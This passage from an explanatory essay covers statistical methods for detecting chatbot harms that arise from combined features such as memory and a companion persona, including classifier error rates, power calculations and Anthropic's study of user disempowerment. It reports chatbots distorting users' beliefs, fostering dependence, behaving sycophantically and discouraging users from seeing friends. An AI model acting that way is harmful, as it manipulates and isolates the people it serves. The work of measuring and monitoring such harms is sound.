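The company still has to calculate a rate for each combination, because an overall rate dilutes the effect of a harmful pair, just as the ratio for a single feature does. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the average performance of a predictive model in medicine can mask a decline in certain groups of patients. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

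### Harm that the logs don't contain

A user who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may end up in hospital and never tell the chatbot. Anthropic's paper *Who's in Charge?* reports signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. It describes these figures as likely lower bounds, because the researchers could count only people who revealed the harm in the same conversation.

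Undercounting can also create a false interaction, as uneven reporting does in complaints. People who have both memory and the persona turned on may be more likely to tell the chatbot about a harm, because they are confiding in a companion that remembers them.

Researchers have used hospital records to confirm interactions between several pairs of drugs, but AI companies rarely have data linking a conversation to what happened afterwards. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, say they would like monitoring to eventually include health outcomes. They name separate data stores, privacy and technical problems as obstacles. Even so, they doubt that complaints alone are enough to monitor AI in health.

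Privacy can also prevent a company from linking one user's conversations. Anthropic's researchers had to analyse each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a dependence that developed over weeks. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study a whole year, the researchers had to use conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These may over-represent problems.

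Outsiders usually have no logs. Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about emotional support increased after GPT-4o's release, but they acknowledge that without usage data they can't tell how common such use was or what caused the increase.

Logs are much better than complaints at revealing harm that people enjoy, because people who are pleased with a conversation are unlikely to report it. In Anthropic's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

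### When the classifier is wrong

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a company needs an AI model to classify them. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose harm occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million sessions it would produce these results:

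| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are harmful, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

The false alarms almost completely hide an interaction. If harm is three times as common with both features on, the classifier flags 102.7 of every 10,000 sessions with both and 100.9 of every 10,000 other sessions, a ratio of only 1.02. A small difference in specificity can also create an interaction that isn't there. Suppose a companion talks more affectionately when it remembers the user, and this lowers the classifier's specificity from 99% to 98.9%. The classifier then flags about 10 more harmless sessions per 10,000, compared with the 2 extra harmful sessions per 10,000 from the real interaction.

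Checking the flagged sessions with a second classifier helps a great deal. If it had the same accuracy and independent errors, it would leave 81 true cases and 100 false ones per million sessions. But two models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore prefer a judge from a different model family, and consider agreement with human judgement essential.

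### Clio and Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot logs largely began with Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a tool that uses AI to describe patterns in conversations without showing staff the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A model summarises one aspect of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and removes groups with few chats (for example, under 50) or few users. A model then describes each remaining group, and another grades the description for privacy from 1 to 5. *CLIOPATRA* focuses on ways to extract private information from the results despite these protections.

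The minimum group size makes rare combinations hard to find. If two features are both on in 1% of conversations and three in 10,000 of those conversations are harmful, the company would need nearly 17 million conversations to collect 50 cases. It can avoid this problem by classifying each conversation automatically and counting the results by feature, which doesn't require describing what anyone wrote.

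Researchers have since used Clio or similar methods to study emotional support, companionship and the values that Claude expresses. *Who's in Charge?* started with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those that seemed irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On the same scale, it rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it and the user's vulnerability.

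About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The potential generally rose with each amplifying factor. But the study's charts show each factor separately, so we can't tell from them whether attachment is more dangerous for vulnerable users than we would expect from the separate effects. The study might have had enough data to test this. Opus found moderate or severe vulnerability in about 31,000 conversations and attachment in about 4,000. Even if the two were unrelated, about 86 conversations would have both, and the real number is probably much higher.

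The result would still be hard to interpret, because the same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same transcript. Their definitions also overlap, so a single remark could raise both ratings. For example, severe authority projection includes a user submitting completely to the AI's wisdom, and severely distorted value judgement includes a user trusting only the AI's ethical guidance.

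The researchers compared Opus's ratings with a human rater's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Opus rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in only 0.076% of all conversations, so its false alarm rate for that rating must be far below the 1% in the invented example. But 50 conversations are too few to show how many of those roughly 1,140 severe ratings were correct. Opus was also rating conversations with Claude models, including itself, so it may miss the same problems they do. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

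They also classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over that time, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Risky topics became more common, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new models contributed, or whether different people were giving feedback or users were writing more openly. Anthropic could have separated the models' effect from changes in its users by randomly assigning people to the old and new models.

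### Crossing two features at random

A two-by-two factorial experiment randomly assigns each user to one of four groups: neither feature, memory only, persona only, or both. Random assignment gives each group the same proportion of lonely users on average, which removes confounding that a cohort study can't remove.

Write m₀₀ for the average outcome with neither feature, m₁₀ with memory only, m₀₁ with the persona only and m₁₁ with both. The main effect of memory is its effect averaged over people with and without the persona:

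Main effect = (m₁₀ + m₁₁) / 2 − (m₀₀ + m₀₁) / 2

The interaction is the effect of memory with the persona on, minus its effect with the persona off:

Interaction = (m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)

Both formulas use all four averages, but the main effect gives each one half the weight. If every group has *n* people and the outcome has variance σ², each average has variance σ² / *n*. The variances of independent averages add up, even when we subtract one average from another, and halving an average divides its variance by four:

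Variance of the main effect = 4 × ¼ × σ² / *n* = σ² / *n*

Variance of the interaction = 4 × σ² / *n*

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is twice as large for the interaction as for a main effect. It shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many people. An interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

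The interaction is easier to detect when only the combination does harm. If the combination adds an amount *d*, the interaction is *d* and each main effect is *d* / 2, because half the people with memory also have the persona. The interaction is twice as large as each main effect and has about twice the standard error, so the experiment detects both about equally well. An A/B test of memory alone would also detect a harm if half the participants happened to use the persona. If only 5% did, the average harm would be *d* / 20, and if none did, there would be no harm to detect.

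A company that runs two A/B tests on the same users, with independent random assignment, already has a factorial experiment and only needs to analyse the tests together to find interactions. OpenAI A/B tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update only as a whole, so the test couldn't have shown which changes were interacting.

### How many sessions a rare harm requires

Suppose that a harm occurs in three of every 10,000 sessions with both features on and in one of every 10,000 sessions in each of the other groups. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 per 10,000. The variance of a rare yes-or-no outcome is about equal to its risk, so the four variances add up to 6 per 10,000. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each group needs

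*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0006 / 0.0002² ≈ 118,000 sessions

The total is about 470,000 sessions. If the rates are 100 times lower, each group needs about 11.8 million sessions. Either way, the experiment would have about 35 harmful sessions in the group with both features and about 12 in each of the other groups. As with reports, the number of harmful cases matters most.

These figures assume that the company can identify every harmful session correctly. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity changes them drastically:

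| Rate with both features, and otherwise | Sessions per group, no errors | Sessions per group, with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 in 10,000 | 118,000 | 9.9 million |
| 3 and 1 in a million | 11.8 million | 98 billion |

A large chatbot company might be able to run an experiment with 11.8 million sessions per group, but no company could run one with 98 billion. For the more common harm, having staff read every flagged session would reduce the requirement from 9.9 million to about 131,000 sessions per group, if the readers made no mistakes. They would have to read about 5,300 sessions in total, and the company would need permission to show them those conversations.

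Memory works across sessions, so the company has to assign users rather than sessions to the groups. This increases the number of sessions needed, because one troubled user may have several harmful sessions. If each user has 20 sessions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Unequal groups also increase the number needed. If two overlapping A/B tests each give a feature to 10% of users, only 1% have both, and the company needs about 6.3 million sessions in total instead of 470,000.

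### A trial of voice and conversation topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a factorial trial with an outcome very similar to the invented company's. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, about 109 in each of the nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

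After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than people who used text. The difference for the neutral voice was 0.07. These results are less certain than they look, because the regression has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, as it would if it counted each of the 981 people five times. That would make its standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.2. The engaging voice's effect on dependence would probably survive a correction, but the reported benefits of voice for loneliness would not. In a second model, which allowed for repeated answers from the same person, neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

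The trial crossed voice with topic, but its regression tables contain no test of whether the two interact. Such a test would have had little power. The unexplained variation in dependence had a standard deviation of 0.566 points, so the standard error for an interaction between two modes and two topics would be

2 × 0.566 / √109 = 0.108

The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 0.30 points or larger. The largest effect of voice or topic alone was 0.11 points, and an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size would require about 7,000 people to complete the trial.

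Fang and colleagues tested whether voice and topic interacted with time spent. Longer daily use was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use with the neutral voice than with text. But participants chose how long to talk, so random assignment doesn't rule out confounding in this comparison. The assigned mode also affected how long people talked, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, so heavy users of text may have differed from heavy users of voice in other ways. Nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to people who talk for hours.

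The trial gives better evidence about an interaction between topic and a user's circumstances. Researchers can't randomise how much trouble people already have with a chatbot, but they can randomise the topic among people who have different amounts of trouble. Each additional point of initial problematic use predicted about 0.27 more points of final problematic use with non-personal conversations than with open-ended ones. This result holds after the correction to the standard errors. However, the researchers measured initial problematic use after a week with the assigned chatbot, which might already have affected it.

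More than 60% of enrolled participants are missing from the final analysis because they dropped out or didn't follow the instructions. If different groups lost different kinds of people, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. This was less of a problem in a later set of trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Of the 1,506 people in its single-exposure study, 86.5% returned a month later, and the researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups.

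### Randomising a suspected harm

An ethics board approved the study by Fang and colleagues, and every participant gave informed consent. The researchers provided information about mental health support with each survey and watched for extreme use. In an ordinary A/B test, users often don't know they are taking part.

The experiment with 118,000 sessions per group would cause about 24 extra harmful sessions in the group with both features. That may be acceptable if the harm is a forgotten instruction, but not if it is a suicide attempt. Whether the experiment is acceptable also depends on what would happen without it. If everyone already has both features, turning memory off for a random half of persona users adds no suspected risk and may protect some of them. If a company already plans to release a feature gradually, it can randomise who gets it first and compare the groups until everyone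 has it.

The company should decide in advance when to stop the experiment. A betting test like the one Dai and colleagues use for reports would let it check the results after every case. The company could also measure an earlier and milder outcome, such as a chatbot discouraging someone from seeing friends. This would be more common, so the experiment would need fewer people, but a change in the milder outcome might not lead to a change in the serious one.

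### Replays and simulated users

A company can test a combination of features without exposing users to it by replaying past conversations offline. It stops each conversation at a certain message and generates the next reply with neither feature, each feature alone, and both. It can choose the conversations in which harm seems most likely. If 15% of replies were harmful with both features on and 5% otherwise, about 210 conversations under each of the four settings would be enough to detect the interaction. Using the same conversations under every setting removes some of the variation, so fewer could be enough.

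A replay is reliable for only one reply, because the user's next message in the log answered the original reply, and nobody knows what the user would have written after a different one. Replays are therefore much better at detecting a data leak or a bad answer than a dependence that grows over weeks. A silent "shadow" trial, which Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues include among the steps before a full release, works similarly with current cases.

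Anthropic's researchers tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training, favors disempowering replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations designed to tempt a model into a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 that most often drew one. They generated 32 replies to each and ranked them by the preference model's scores. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowerment much more or less common. The conversations were not typical of real use, and the AI grader sometimes gave different ratings to replies with no apparent difference.

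Simulated users can continue a conversation for many turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues found an interaction in only 810 simulated conversations, partly because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. A simulated user can't lose sleep or stop taking medication, so these experiments measure the chatbot's behaviour, not harm to people. But if turning memory on makes the persona far more likely to discourage simulated users from seeing friends, the company could turn memory off for persona users without first testing the combination on real people.
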